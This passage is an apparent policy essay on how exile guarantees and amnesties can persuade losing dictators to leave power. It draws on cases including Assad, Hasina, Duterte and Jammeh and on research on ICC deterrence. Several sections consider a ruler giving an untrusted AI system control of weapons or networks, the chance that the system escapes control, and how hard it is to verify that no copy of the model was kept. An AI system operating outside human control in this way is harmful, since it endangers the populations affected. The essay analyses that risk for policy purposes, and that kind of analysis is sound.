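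The Emirates' reported refusal to take Assad supports the theory. In an earlier period, Idi Amin found a comfortable home in Saudi Arabia, another rich Gulf state. If Assad's aides told the truth, he asked the Emirates for refuge before he went to Moscow, and they refused because they feared a backlash over his record. The timing also fits, since Assad fought on for 13 years and left only when no army would save him. The rulers Krcmaric describes as clinging to power may do so until the last day and then flee.

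The revised claim, that culpable leaders now flee only to hosts able to resist pressure, fits Assad better. But it risks becoming circular, because any host that keeps its guest could be called "able to resist". Testing it would require rating hosts beforehand, by a measure such as dependence on Western aid, and then seeing which ones gave people up. Two older exiles provide a rough check. Ethiopia's former dictator Mengistu Haile Mariam fled to Zimbabwe in 1991, and Zimbabwe kept him even after an Ethiopian court sentenced him to death in 2008. Hissène Habré of Chad fled in 1990 to Senegal, which had much closer Western ties. Senegal sheltered him for more than twenty years before arresting him in 2013, and a special court there convicted him in 2016.

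Maduro is a poor test of the theory. The United States charged him with drug and weapons offences, not atrocities. UN investigators have accused his security forces of thousands of unlawful killings, so he might meet Krcmaric's threshold for culpability, but he had most reason to fear an American trial. He also reportedly had at least two possible hosts but refused to leave.

### What an AI system might have changed

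Taylor and Assad agreed to leave only when they had almost no chance of winning. If Assad had been offered the AI system from the numerical example on his last evening, Russia's promise would have had to be more than 87.5% reliable for exile to be his better option. Without the system, the threshold was 5%.

Assad spent his last ten days in power asking Russia, Iran and Iraq to save him, and all of them had reasons to say no. An AI system able to stop the rebels' drones could have helped him without any foreign government risking its troops. We can only guess whether he would have used one that nobody could vouch for, but he was clearly looking for help and had shown little concern for how his choices affected other Syrians.

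Assad's departure might not have ended the danger either. He told his commanders to hold out and left without telling them, while his brother still commanded troops outside the capital. If one of those officers had controlled an AI system, Russia's offer to Assad would have given that officer no reason to leave it off.

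## How an exit guarantee can be made to last

When Charles Taylor handed over power in 2003, he gave up most of his bargaining power in a single day, while Nigeria's side of the deal was supposed to last for years. Most exit guarantees work in this order. The leader gives up the army, the police and the treasury first. Other people must then keep their promises for the rest of the leader's life, although they already have what they wanted. Different people can break the deal at each stage:

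1. During the departure, rebels or the leader's own officers can seize the leader before the plane takes off.
2. Once in power, the new government can repeal an amnesty, bring charges or demand extradition.
3. The host government can hand the leader over when sheltering them becomes costly, or after it loses power itself.
4. Foreign and international courts can issue warrants at any time. They usually promised nothing, and their prosecutors don't take orders from the diplomats who did.

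At home, both the opposition leaders who negotiated the deal and politicians who rise to power later may break it. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) point out in *Dealing with Dictators* that the later politicians have even less reason to respect the deal, because they never agreed to it.

Some mediators also want to leave room for a later trial. In *‘Accountability Is Deferred Rather Than Delivered’*, an interview by Baradhan, the conflict-resolution scholar Johannes Langer advises them to keep blanket amnesties out of agreements and to protect the people gathering evidence. Langer notes that Slobodan Milošević of Serbia and Taylor both faced trial only after losing power. The advice makes sense for victims, but it gives a ruler who hears it good reason to suspect that an offer of safety is temporary.

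### India and Sheikh Hasina

A host that can resist pressure protects a leader at the third stage, whatever the successor and the courts do. Russia has protected Bashar al-Assad in this way. India's treatment of Sheikh Hasina, who governed Bangladesh for 15 years, is a more complicated example.

Hasina fled to India on 5 August 2024 during a student-led uprising. The UN reported that nearly 1,400 people had died in her government's crackdown. In November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence for crimes against humanity. Her own government had set up that tribunal in 2010 to try crimes from the 1971 war of independence.

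Bangladesh has repeatedly asked India to extradite Sheikh Hasina, and India has so far declined to hand her over, according to ABC News' *Ousted Bangladeshi leader Sheikh Hasina to return from exile in December* (2026). The two countries' 2013 extradition treaty lets India reject a request that it considers politically motivated or not made in good faith (IANS's *Hasina’s announcement to return to Bangladesh revives debate on ICT trial*, 2026). But India has not formally refused. Its foreign ministry said on 25 November 2026 that it was still examining the request, which lets India keep hosting her without ruling out extradition.

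By early December India had sheltered Hasina for 28 months, three months less than Nigeria sheltered Taylor. The pressure on India has come mainly from Bangladesh, a much smaller neighbour, so the case is weak evidence of how India would respond to pressure from a great power.

Hasina has announced that she will return to Bangladesh on 16 December, the anniversary of the country's victory in 1971. Bangladesh has refused her a passport, and a junior minister said she could come back only "in handcuffs or under strict surveillance". A prosecutor said that she had missed the deadline for an appeal and that nothing in law would prevent her execution, although the president can grant clemency, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Hasina announces December 16 return to Bangladesh despite death sentence* (2026).

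India's foreign ministry called a voluntary return by Hasina "a matter separate from the extradition request" (bdnews24, *India says Hasina's plan to return to Bangladesh is ‘separate from extradition request’*, 2026). If she went, India would be rid of a diplomatic burden without having handed her over. Flight arrangements have stalled, but on 5 December she was still vowing to return that month (AFP, *Bangladesh's Hasina*, 2026).

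She may have made the vow partly to rally supporters, whose party could not take part in February's election. If she means it, she prefers a small chance of regaining influence to safety without politics.

### Constitutions written by the outgoing regime

A ruler who expects to stay in the country after leaving power can try to protect themselves by writing the rules that the next government will inherit. Albertus and Menaldo studied 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. They recorded whether the new democracy kept a constitution written under the dictatorship, and whether the last dictator suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office.

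| Constitution at the transition | Transitions | Last dictator punished |
|---|---|---|
| Written under the dictatorship | 54 | 5 (9%) |
| Democratic, new or restored | 59 | 14 (24%) |

When General Augusto Pinochet left Chile's presidency in 1990, his constitution was still in force. It gave figures from his regime lifetime seats in the Senate, tilted the electoral system in their favour and let the military choose its own commanders. Prosecuting him would have required the cooperation of institutions that his allies partly controlled.

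Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why democracies keep such constitutions. Opponents may struggle to build a coalition large enough to change the rules. The army and the old elite can treat any attack on the constitution as a signal to resist together. A government that ignores an immunity clause weakens respect for its other laws. The old elite can also use its advantages to gain new ones, for example by redrawing electoral districts.

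A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution may also be strong enough to escape punishment without it, so the constitution may not be what protects these rulers. Albertus and Menaldo tried to separate the constitution's effect from the ruler's strength. They used a country's long history of organised government, and the strength of its legislature under the dictatorship, to predict whether the constitution would survive, and they still found a protective effect. But this method works only if those two factors affect the ruler's fate through the constitution alone, and a strong legislature could also contain many allies who protect a former ruler in other ways.

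The one-year limit also hides later failures. Pinochet counts as unpunished although British police arrested him in 1998, and so does Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea, who left office in 1988 and was convicted in 1996. Milošević counts as punished. Serbia had kept a constitution from his time in power, but it still jailed him within months and then sent him to the tribunal in The Hague.

Still, a guarantee only has to last for the lifetime of the person it protects. Pinochet left the presidency at 74. Chilean courts stripped him of his immunity after he returned from Britain, but he died at 91 without a conviction. A ruler who left office at 45 would need a guarantee that lasted decades longer.

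A ruler three weeks from defeat could not protect himself by writing the constitution, because rebels about to take the capital have no reason to accept it. In addition, every case in the data ended in democracy, which a rebel victory may not bring. Writing the rules can help a ruler who starts negotiating while he is still fairly strong, long before an AI system looks like the last resort.

### Duterte's allies turned against him

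Former rulers can also rely on allies in office. Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines seemed well protected when his presidency ended in 2022. His daughter Sara became vice-president after campaigning alongside the new president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who said he would not cooperate with the ICC.

The alliance between the two families collapsed. Sara Duterte left the cabinet in 2024, and in February 2025 the lower house of Congress, which Marcos's allies controlled, impeached her. On 11 March police arrested her father at Manila airport on an ICC warrant and put him on a plane to The Hague the same day. Two months later, while he was in a Dutch cell, the voters of Davao elected him mayor. He was still popular, but that did not protect him from a president who controlled the police.

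Duterte had taken the Philippines out of the ICC in 2019. That did not protect him either, because the court kept jurisdiction over alleged crimes committed before the withdrawal took effect. The charges cover November 2011 to March 2019 and list 84 murders, which prosecutors call a sample of a far larger number.

Before Duterte's trial opened in November 2026, a panel of experts found the 81-year-old fit to take part. Prosecutors plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses, and he could receive a life sentence, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026). The trial is expected to run well into 2027, according to CNA's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte faces ICC murder trial* (2026).

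A former ruler's remaining influence can give a successor a reason to break the promise, especially if the ruler's family could win the next election. The protection is firmer when it belongs to an institution. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 gave the outgoing National Party a share in government until 1999 and protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement. Albertus and Menaldo find that personalist dictators, who have no strong party or army behind them, are more likely to face punishment than leaders of military or single-party regimes.

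### Evidence held against the successors

A departing regime may keep files that could ruin the people replacing it. As long as both sides can expose each other, each has a reason to stay quiet. The political scientist Monika Nalepa uses this mechanism to explain why Poland's former dissidents did not move quickly against the communists after the negotiated transition of 1989. The secret police had recruited informers inside the opposition, whose leaders did not know how many of their colleagues the files would expose.

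The restraint weakened as parties with less to hide gained power. In 1997 Poland adopted a law requiring senior officials to declare any past work for the secret police. Prosecutors put the last communist leader, Wojciech Jaruzelski, on trial over the shooting of workers in 1970 and the imposition of martial law in 1981, but he died before a verdict.

Secret files are a poor basis for a mediated guarantee. They give the former ruler leverage only over the people named in them, and that leverage ends once they are published. They may even make the ruler less safe, since a successor who fears exposure could kill the ruler to prevent it.

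### Deferral by the UN Security Council

Article 16 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, lets the Security Council stop an investigation or prosecution for 12 months. The Council can renew the pause every year, without limit. Each resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, and the Council must invoke its powers to deal with threats to peace.

The Council has never used Article 16 to protect a particular leader. In 2002 and 2003, at the insistence of the United States, it shielded peacekeepers whose countries had not joined the court. The United States gave up seeking another renewal in 2004. The African Union asked for a deferral for President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, but the Council did not grant it. In 2013 a resolution to defer the cases against Kenya's president and his deputy received seven of the nine votes it needed.

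A Council deferral must be renewed every year, which makes it weak protection over a long exile. Suppose each renewal has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others. Twenty years of protection require 19 renewals, and the chance that all of them pass is 0.95^19, or about 38%. Even ten years require nine renewals, each of which would need a 98.5% chance of passing to reach the 87.5% reliability that exile needed to beat the AI gamble in the earlier example. If the deferral lapsed, the host could still refuse to cooperate with an arrest, but the leader would again depend on the host alone.

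A deferral also leaves national courts free to act. It is more useful as a temporary measure. One or two years without an active ICC case could give a ruler enough time to travel to talks and move abroad, and the Council could refuse to renew the deferral if the ruler started plotting a return.

### Ali Abdullah Saleh's immunity law

In November 2011, after months of protests and fighting, Yemen's President Ali Abdullah Saleh signed a deal brokered by neighbouring Gulf states. The deal called for an immunity law, which parliament passed in January 2012. The law gave Saleh complete immunity from prosecution and protected his officials only for politically motivated acts. His vice-president took over the following month.

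The law worked in the narrow sense that no Yemeni court tried him. But the deal did not require him to leave the country or give up politics. He kept the leadership of the ruling party, and his relatives and loyal officers still commanded some of the best army units. In 2014 his supporters helped the Houthis, a rebel movement he had once fought, seize the capital. The Security Council then imposed an asset freeze and a travel ban on him. In December 2017 he broke with the Houthis, and they killed him within days.

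An immunity law has the same legal limits as an amnesty, and neither can prevent a former leader from being killed. Saleh's case also shows that making a guarantee durable can conflict with making it acceptable. Langer would accept lenient treatment of serious offenders only if they lose political or military power, tell the truth and face some judicial oversight. But the protections that Albertus and Menaldo describe work largely because the old regime keeps some of its power. The conflict is presumably sharper where AI is involved, because a former ruler who kept loyal security forces might also keep their AI systems.

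### Why successors want exiles to stay out of politics

Former leaders can also cause trouble from abroad. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *I'll Be Back?*, tested whether exiled rulers make their home countries less stable. One test compared countries over time, looking at civil conflicts, coups and protests. The other compared leaders who escaped into exile with leaders who were killed by their opponents, to reduce the risk that any difference arose because the exiled leaders' countries were already less stable. Both tests linked exiled leaders to more instability at home.

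The comparison with dead leaders helps isolate the effect of having a former ruler alive abroad, but it doesn't show that exile is a bad bargain. Mediators usually choose between exile and more war, and an exile who encourages protests may still do less harm than a ruler who shells a city.

Exiles can influence events at home by gathering resources, sending money to activists and lobbying the host to intervene, according to Good Authority. In August 2026 Hasina spoke by audio link to an event in New Delhi and called for an end to the ban on her party. Relations between India and Bangladesh suffered, and within days Bangladesh renewed its demand for her extradition, according to The New Indian Express' *Bangladesh renews Hasina's extradition demand as Indian envoy meets PM Rahman* (2026). Gulf News reported that in November, after weeks of crude bombs, arson and road blockades, the Bangladeshi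 government accused her supporters of trying to create chaos before her planned return.

A new government therefore has good reason to insist that an exile stay out of politics. But the rule gives the host an excuse to end its protection later. If the terms forbid "political activity", a host that wants the exile gone could decide that a phone call to a former minister was a breach. A ruler who foresees this will trust the offer less, even if they intend to obey the rule.

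Narrower terms would reduce the problem. They could ban specific acts, such as broadcasting to the home country, funding armed groups or meeting serving officers. A panel chosen by both sides could judge complaints. The first penalty could be moving the exile to a more remote house or taking away a telephone, and the host could expel the exile only for a proven attempt to retake power by force. The terms would also have to cover AI. An exile with a copy of a capable model might need fewer followers to run a propaganda campaign or a cyberattack, although no known case has tested this.

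### Combining several guarantees

West African mediators put together guarantees for Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia, who had lost an election and refused to leave. In January 2017, as he prepared to go, the regional bloc ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN issued a joint declaration covering his and his family's safety and his freedom to return. ECOWAS also undertook to prevent the seizure of property "lawfully belonging" to him, according to Bloomberg's *West Africa to Ensure Jammeh Keeps Assets, Won’t Be Sanctioned*. In an unusual clause, the three organisations promised to work to protect any country that took him in from "harassment, intimidation and all other pressures and sanctions", according to the text published by Citi FM.

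The promises to Jammeh were weaker than they sounded. In the text published by UNOWAS, the UN's office for West Africa and the Sahel, the organisations only "commit to work with" the Gambian government to ensure his security and rights. Senegal's foreign minister told Reuters that Jammeh's team had drafted a declaration giving him "essentially impunity", but that nobody had signed it (ThisDay, 2017). According to The Point (2026), neither the Gambia nor the three organisations signed a concrete agreement on his return.

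Later events confirmed the doubts. In December 2024 ECOWAS approved a special tribunal for crimes committed under Jammeh's rule. In September 2026 the United States returned $2.5 million to the Gambia from property bought with misappropriated public money, to support people harmed by Jammeh's corruption, according to Transparency International's *US returns $2.5 million to The Gambia from confiscated assets*. The return did not breach the declaration, which covered only lawful property and did not bind the United States. But the package had achieved its immediate aim, since Jammeh left without a battle.

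A stronger package for the ruler in the hypothetical civil war would give each promise to someone able to keep it:

| Element | Breach it makes less likely | Breach still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral escort to the airport | Rebels or officers seize the ruler on the way out | An armed group outside the deal attacks |
| Host outside the ICC and not dependent on Western aid | The host gives way to foreign pressure | A new host government trades the ruler for something it wants |
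| Written pledge by major powers not to punish the host | Those powers press for a handover | A later government disowns the pledge |
| Security Council deferral | The ICC proceeds during the first year | The Council doesn't renew it, or a national court acts |
| Seats in the new government for the old ruling party | The successor demands extradition | The party turns against its former leader |
| Independent panel to judge breaches of the exile terms | The host invents a pretext | The host ignores the panel |

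These elements can reinforce each other because an exile usually loses protection only if somebody demands a handover and the host agrees. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a serious demand and a 25% chance that the host gives in to it. Exile then fails 20% of the time, which is too often to beat the AI gamble. If seats in government cut the chance of a demand to 60% and the powers' pledge cuts the chance that the host gives in to 15%, the risk falls to 9% and exile becomes the better option.

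The calculation covers only handovers, so assassination would add to the risk. The two chances also have to be estimated together, because the same event can raise both. In Taylor's case, the United States supported the government that asked for him and had influence over the host.

A package meant to prevent rulers from recklessly enlisting AI must also say that the guarantee lapses if the ruler gives an untrusted AI system control of weapons or networks. Otherwise, the ruler could try the AI first and still leave safely if it failed. The ruler would also have to hand over the system and its access codes before leaving. Inspectors might confirm that the drones were grounded, but they would find it much harder to prove that nobody had kept a copy of the model.

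## Whether offering exits rewards atrocity and blackmail

If a guarantee persuades one ruler to leave, other rulers will notice, and it could encourage them to behave worse in two ways. The first is moral hazard, in which protection from the consequences of an act makes the act more likely. A ruler who expects a safe exit may therefore commit worse acts earlier. The second is blackmail, in which a ruler acquires a catastrophic threat to trade for a better exit. The blackmailer may have no other use for the threat, whereas in moral hazard the ruler wants to commit the atrocity anyway.

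### Does the prospect of trial deter atrocities?

Moral hazard matters only if fear of punishment restrains rulers. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, examined countries with recent civil wars. They estimated that governments that had joined the ICC deliberately killed about 47% fewer civilians than otherwise similar governments that had not. The link between membership and fewer killings was stronger where governments received more foreign aid, which suggests that some feared losing aid as well as facing trial.

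Governments that already meant to behave better may have been more likely to join. Jo and Simmons compared members with similar non-members and still found the effect, but matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. The results also come mostly from calmer times. About 70% of the yearly observations involved no civil war and, excluding Rwanda in 1994, the average government killed 34 civilians a year.

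The evidence is weaker for rebels. After correcting an error in their data, Jo and Simmons (2017) found that rebels in member countries killed about 70% more civilians. Investigations and warrants were still associated with slightly less killing by rebels, but that result was only marginally significant.

Jacqueline McAllister's 2023 study of African civil wars reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Dancy (2024) reports in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* that McAllister found signs that the court deterred rebels, who have been easier to arrest, but not governments. The two studies could both be right if joining the court restrains governments in ordinary years but has little effect once they are fighting a war. In that case, McAllister's result applies better to a ruler who is already losing a war.

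Krcmaric's dissertation finds that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass killing after 1998 than before. He argues that they hold back to keep exile available. His book gives the example of Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso. After protesters set fire to the parliament in 2014, Compaoré resigned and fled to Côte d'Ivoire without having ordered a massacre.

The fivefold drop is weaker evidence than Krcmaric's finding on exile because it only compares one period with another. Anything else that changed around 1998, such as the growth of peacekeeping, could explain part of the drop.

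If Krcmaric is right, leaders refrain from atrocities because committing them would rule out a safe exile. Making exile safe for everyone would remove that incentive. Offering exits might also do harm even if no ruler weighs the odds of punishment. Dancy finds that atrocity-level violence declines over time in countries whose nationals have received more and longer sentences from international courts, and thinks this is mainly because punishment expresses a norm against such violence. On that view, giving a mass killer a comfortable exile would suggest that the violence was acceptable.

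But rulers with no safe exit commit atrocities too. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2017) found that governments or their allies killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of the uprisings they studied. Such killings were less likely when the uprising was nonviolent. Perkoski and Chenoweth suggest that leaders whose own safety is threatened may turn to mass killing as a last resort. *Do International Criminal Tribunals Deter or Exacerbate Humanitarian Atrocities?* (Ku and Nzelibe, 2006) likewise warns that the prospect of prosecution may sometimes make atrocities more likely.

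### Ending today's war or preventing tomorrow's crimes

An exit can save lives in the present war but lead to more deaths in later ones. Suppose a deal with one ruler would save 5,000 people. Forty other rulers are watching, and each has a 5% chance of beginning a mass killing that would kill 10,000 people, so the expected toll is 20,000. If the deal raises each ruler's chance to 6%, it adds 4,000 expected deaths and is just worth making, but at 7% it adds 8,000 and is not. Nobody can measure the effect of a single deal precisely enough to distinguish a rise to 6% from a rise to 7%.

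In *Consequences of the Threat of Prosecution* (2021), a review of Krcmaric's book, former US diplomat Joyce Leader favors keeping the threat of trial and looking for other ways to shorten wars. That is reasonable where other ways exist, but there is little time to find them when a ruler is three weeks from defeat.

The calculation changes when a ruler might empower an untrusted AI system. If the ruler's plan carries a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, stopping the plan saves another 10,000 lives on average, and the deal is worth making even if it raises the other rulers' chances to 7%. A ruler who understands this also knows that making the plan look more dangerous can bring a better offer.

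### Acquiring a threat in order to sell it

Suppose outsiders offer an exit worth 20 to a ruler without a dangerous AI system and one worth 40 to a ruler who has such a system, because the second ruler is the more urgent problem. Any ruler who plans to leave can then gain 20 by acquiring a system first, which is worthwhile whenever the system costs less than 20, even if it never wins a battle. Outsiders must therefore never improve an exit offer because a leader has acquired a threat.

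| Exit offered without AI | Exit offered with AI | What acquiring AI does to the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | Adds 20 |
| 20 | 20 | Adds nothing |
| 20 | 0 | Costs 20 |

If the exit offer stays the same when a ruler makes a threat, the ruler gains nothing by threatening. But only an offer that gets worse also discourages the ruler from trying the AI system first and leaving if it fails.

*What shall we do with the bad dictator?* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2013) formally models a similar problem. In the model, outsiders have promised to punish a dictator and would lose credibility by breaking that promise. They use the atrocities the dictator has committed so far to estimate how many more will follow. If they expect enough further atrocities, they offer an amnesty despite the loss of credibility. The most brutal dictators get this offer without changing their behavior. Slightly less brutal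 ones have a reason to kill more people than they otherwise would, so that outsiders mistake them for the most brutal kind.

A court that makes amnesties more embarrassing should deter some people from becoming dictators. But in the model, such a court also raises the amount of killing needed to obtain an amnesty, so some of those who still become dictators kill more.

Larcom and colleagues offer two possible examples of leaders using violence to win an exit, but neither is clear. Joseph Kony's fighters killed at least 800 people in about three weeks from Christmas Day 2008, months after he failed to sign a peace agreement. But Ugandan aircraft had bombed his camps shortly before, so the massacres may have been reprisals. Bosco Ntaganda's rebels attacked the city of Goma in 2012, and their spokesman said they only wanted the government to negotiate. Neither man escaped his ICC warrant through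 these attacks.

More broadly, Kim found that rebels killed more civilians when they still had a chance of a safe deal, although the support for this finding is modest. When the rebels' home country had joined the ICC, membership by the country sheltering them was associated with about 146 fewer civilian deaths per group each year. Kim thinks that rebels with no hope of a deal try to avoid attention and have less to gain from looking dangerous.

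### When the worst penalty already applies

Punishing every crime severely removes marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages an offender from committing a worse crime. The economist George Stigler described this problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974), an essay first published in 1970. He wrote that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000, and that if the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, it does nothing to deter an attacker from going on to murder.

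Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, tested the idea with data on prisoners in the United States and found that where penalties rose more steeply with the seriousness of the offence, crimes tended to be less severe. The same reasoning applies to heads of state, though they differ greatly from prisoners.

Like Stigler's thief, a ruler who has presided over mass killing but has not yet enlisted AI has little further punishment to fear. The ICC can already impose a life sentence, and the rebels may intend to execute the ruler. The court's founding treaty does not make it a crime to give an untrusted AI system control of weapons, and even if it did, an extra charge would hardly matter to someone already facing life in prison or execution.

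Outsiders can still threaten to withdraw an exit, but only if they have offered one. If safe exile is worth 40 to a ruler and certain to last, losing it is a penalty of 40 for enlisting AI, but that penalty falls to zero for culpable rulers if they cannot have exile at all. Closing exile to these rulers may deter a first massacre, but it removes a reason for those who have already committed one not to commit another.

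Culpable leaders seem to respond to incentives. *Without an army* (2023) reports that ICC indictments reduced further atrocities by armed groups linked to the people indicted. It attributes this partly to "assurance", which in work on deterrence usually means a believable promise not to punish those who stop.

Outsiders could also try to create marginal deterrence by reserving punishment for the worst act. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) concludes that for less harmful acts, expected penalties should rise by less than the harm does, which leaves room for a steeper penalty for worse acts. But the "less harmful" acts here would include massacres, and punishing them lightly would give up some of the deterrence that Krcmaric found.

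Another way is to keep the same maximum sentence for both acts and pursue one of them harder. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* shows that equal penalties can be best when enforcers can set their effort separately for each act. Governments could, for example, promise heavy sanctions on any country that shelters a ruler who enlisted AI, and put less pressure on the hosts of other exiles. A ruler guilty only of massacres might still escape trial, so this policy reduces the moral hazard without removing it.

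### Designing an exit that gets worse

An exit offer that lapses if a ruler enlists AI deters him only as well as outsiders can detect that he has done so. Suppose they notice 70% of cases and wrongly accuse 20% of the rulers who have held back. An exile offer worth 40 then has an expected value of 32 to a ruler who holds back and 12 to one who enlists AI. The penalty for enlisting is 20, half of what it would be with perfect information. False accusations reduce the penalty as much as missed cases do at the same rate, because a ruler who expects to be wrongly accused has less reason to hold back.

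If the offer lapses completely, a ruler who has already enlisted AI also has no reason to stop. A graded offer avoids this. Exile worth 40 could be open only to a ruler who has not enlisted AI, while one who has installed a system but gives it up before using it could get a prison cell in a country without the death penalty, worth 15 in the earlier example. That is too little to reward acquiring the system but better than ruin.

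The lesser offer has to end when the ruler starts using the AI system. If the ruler could use the system, lose and still claim the cell, the gamble would be worth up to 35 + 0.65 × 15, or about 45, which is more than leaving at once would be worth.

A ruler who leaves after enlisting AI would still have to hand over the system and its access codes. But outsiders should not offer anything extra for them, since that would recreate the offers of 20 and 40.

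Deadlines discourage a leader from stalling, which matters if the technical staff need another week to get the AI system running. In September 1994 American aircraft were already flying towards Haiti when its military ruler, Raoul Cédras, agreed to give up power by 15 October in a deal that included an amnesty. He left for Panama in October. In March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq, but Hussein stayed and the invasion began.

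In both cases an army was ready to enforce the deadline. If nobody is ready to enforce a deadline, rulers will probably expect an extension. A deadline that holds leaves the ruler with nothing to lose once it passes, so the safest deadline is one that passes before the ruler can obtain a capable AI system.

### Would outsiders hold to a lapsed offer?

Outsiders would have to refuse a leader a better deal just when refusing is most dangerous. Larcom and colleagues quote David Cameron, then British prime minister, who said in November 2012 that he wanted Bashar al-Assad to face justice but that a safe exit "could be arranged". They also cite a 2013 account that British intelligence was arranging asylum in Equatorial Guinea for Muammar Gaddafi when he was already under a warrant from the ICC, of which Britain is a member.

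Suppose outsiders believe that giving in to blackmail once would lead to 1,000 deaths later by encouraging other blackmailers. They should refuse a ruler whose AI system has a 10% chance of killing 5,000 people, because that is 500 expected deaths. If the system has the same chance of killing a million, the expected toll is 100,000, and they will probably give in. A rule against giving in is therefore weakest against the worst threats, which gives a blackmailer reason to seek the most dangerous system available. One government is also enough to break the rule, and a frightened neighbour may do so whatever the others have agreed.

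Governments face a similar choice when kidnappers demand a ransom. Larcom and colleagues say that rulers who escalate are like hostage-takers who begin brutally to force the authorities to negotiate. Ronald Reagan's administration publicly refused to bargain with hostage-takers, but in 1985 and 1986 it secretly supplied arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon. Three hostages came home, and in the autumn of 1986 kidnappers in Beirut seized three more Americans. The arms sales did not end the kidnappings, though they may not have caused the new ones.

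Refusing to give in to blackmail can also do harm. In 2014 the Islamic State group murdered American and British hostages, whose governments would not pay, and released French and Spanish ones, reportedly for ransom. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigners they can reach, so one country's refusal to pay does little to protect its citizens from kidnapping while other countries pay.

These cases support the reasoning about incentives, but they are little evidence of how often governments would keep to a rule against concessions in a crisis over AI. A government can survive the deaths of a few hostages and hope that its reputation will protect others later, but it might not survive one mistake about a catastrophic AI system. An untrusted AI system is also a poor tool for blackmail, because a ruler who cannot control it cannot promise to keep it harmless in return for concessions.

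A ruler who gives up the AI system also loses the leverage that produced the deal, which gives outsiders an advantage. Governments could announce in advance that they will honour exits accepted before a ruler enlists AI, but not exits obtained by threats. The distrust that weakens ordinary exit guarantees would then discourage blackmail. If a ruler values an extorted exit at 40 but thinks it has only a 30% chance of lasting, its expected value is 12, less than a dependable exit worth 20 for leaving without AI. However, the ruler could keep a hidden copy of the model, so preventing the ruler from getting the model at all is safer than relying on outsiders' resolve.

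### What victims are owed

Some people would oppose these exits even if they saved lives. When a ruler has ordered mass murder, they argue, the government owes the survivors and the families of the dead the truth about what happened, compensation, and a trial of those responsible. On this view, these claims belong to the victims, so a mediator or a foreign government has no right to trade them away. International law partly supports this view. The UN convention against torture, for example, obliges member states to extradite suspected torturers found on their territory or submit their cases for prosecution.

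Exits also make punishment depend on power. The human rights lawyer Reed Brody, quoted by Larcom and colleagues, said that someone who kills one person goes to jail, while someone who kills 20,000 gets political asylum. An exit offered to reduce risks from AI may seem even worse, because the victims would give up justice partly for the safety of strangers abroad.

One reply is that punishment cannot give victims what they are owed. Dancy, drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, argues that no sentence could be proportionate to such crimes, so punishment should aim to prevent more of them. This is not convincing on its own, because victims may still be owed a sentence, even one that is far too small. Mavronicola and Pinto (2025), in *Challenging Punishment as the Justice Norm in the Face of Ongoing Atrocities*, question the assumption that justice for atrocities must mean punishment. Some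 victims may care more about ending the violence or finding the dead, but others want a trial, and nobody else can waive their claim to one.

The better reply is that people who will die if the war continues, or if an AI system escapes control, also have a claim to protection, and a later trial cannot help them. If an exit is the only realistic way to save them, it can be justified even though it wrongs earlier victims. The exit does not cancel what those victims are owed. Investigators can still establish the facts and courts can still seize stolen property while the ruler is abroad. Governments that gain safety from the deal should help pay the victims' compensation.

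This reply doesn't justify every exit. If a ruler is about to fall anyway and has no means of doing greater harm, a safe exit would deprive the victims of a trial and protect only the ruler.

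## Amnesty for officials and soldiers who abandon a leader

A ruler can keep fighting only if officers pass on orders and soldiers carry them out. An offer of exile covers only the ruler, as Bashar al-Assad's commanders found when he left them behind. An amnesty can be offered directly to subordinates, so it might work even if the ruler refuses every offer of exile. It is also easier to justify, because most subordinates have done less harm than the ruler.

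### Why officers wait for one another

Defection is a coordination problem. An officer who deserts alone risks arrest or death, but if enough officers leave, the regime falls and can't punish any of them.

Suppose six commanders hold a capital with rebels close by. If all six stay, the regime has a 10% chance of falling, and each defection adds 15 percentage points. A commander who stays keeps a post worth J if the regime survives, and goes to prison, worth 0, if it falls. A commander who leaves gets S if the regime falls, and dies, also worth 0, if it survives. If q is the chance that the regime falls, leaving is better when

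qS > (1 − q)J

Without an amnesty, S is 20, because the new government may put defectors on trial as well. An amnesty raises S to 60. In the table, the number of defectors needed includes the commander who is deciding.

| Commander | Value of the post (J) | Defectors needed without amnesty | Defectors needed with amnesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 3 |
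| D | 90 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 120 | 6 | 4 |
| F | 180 | 6 | 5 |

Without an amnesty nobody leaves, because even A would go only if two others did too. The amnesty is enough to make A leave alone. B then follows, and the departures continue until all six have gone. D, E and F would have preferred that nobody left. While all six stayed, D's post was worth 0.9 × 90, or 81, more than the amnesty offers. All three leave only because the earlier departures have made staying too dangerous.

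The regime could easily stop the cascade by raising the value of A's post from 15 to 21. A would then no longer leave first, and the other five would stay as well. A and B could still leave together, but one of them would have to suggest treason to the other.

The amnesty also has to exclude those who stay with the leader to the end. If it covered them, a loyal commander would keep the post if the regime survived and get a payoff of 60 if it collapsed, so nobody would gain by leaving early.

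### How shared crimes hold a regime together

A regime can prevent defections by involving its officers in its crimes, so that they fear any successor. Suppose A took part in a massacre and the amnesty excludes massacres. S is then 20 again for A, who needs two companions to leave, so nobody leaves. The regime therefore has to implicate only the commander most likely to leave first.

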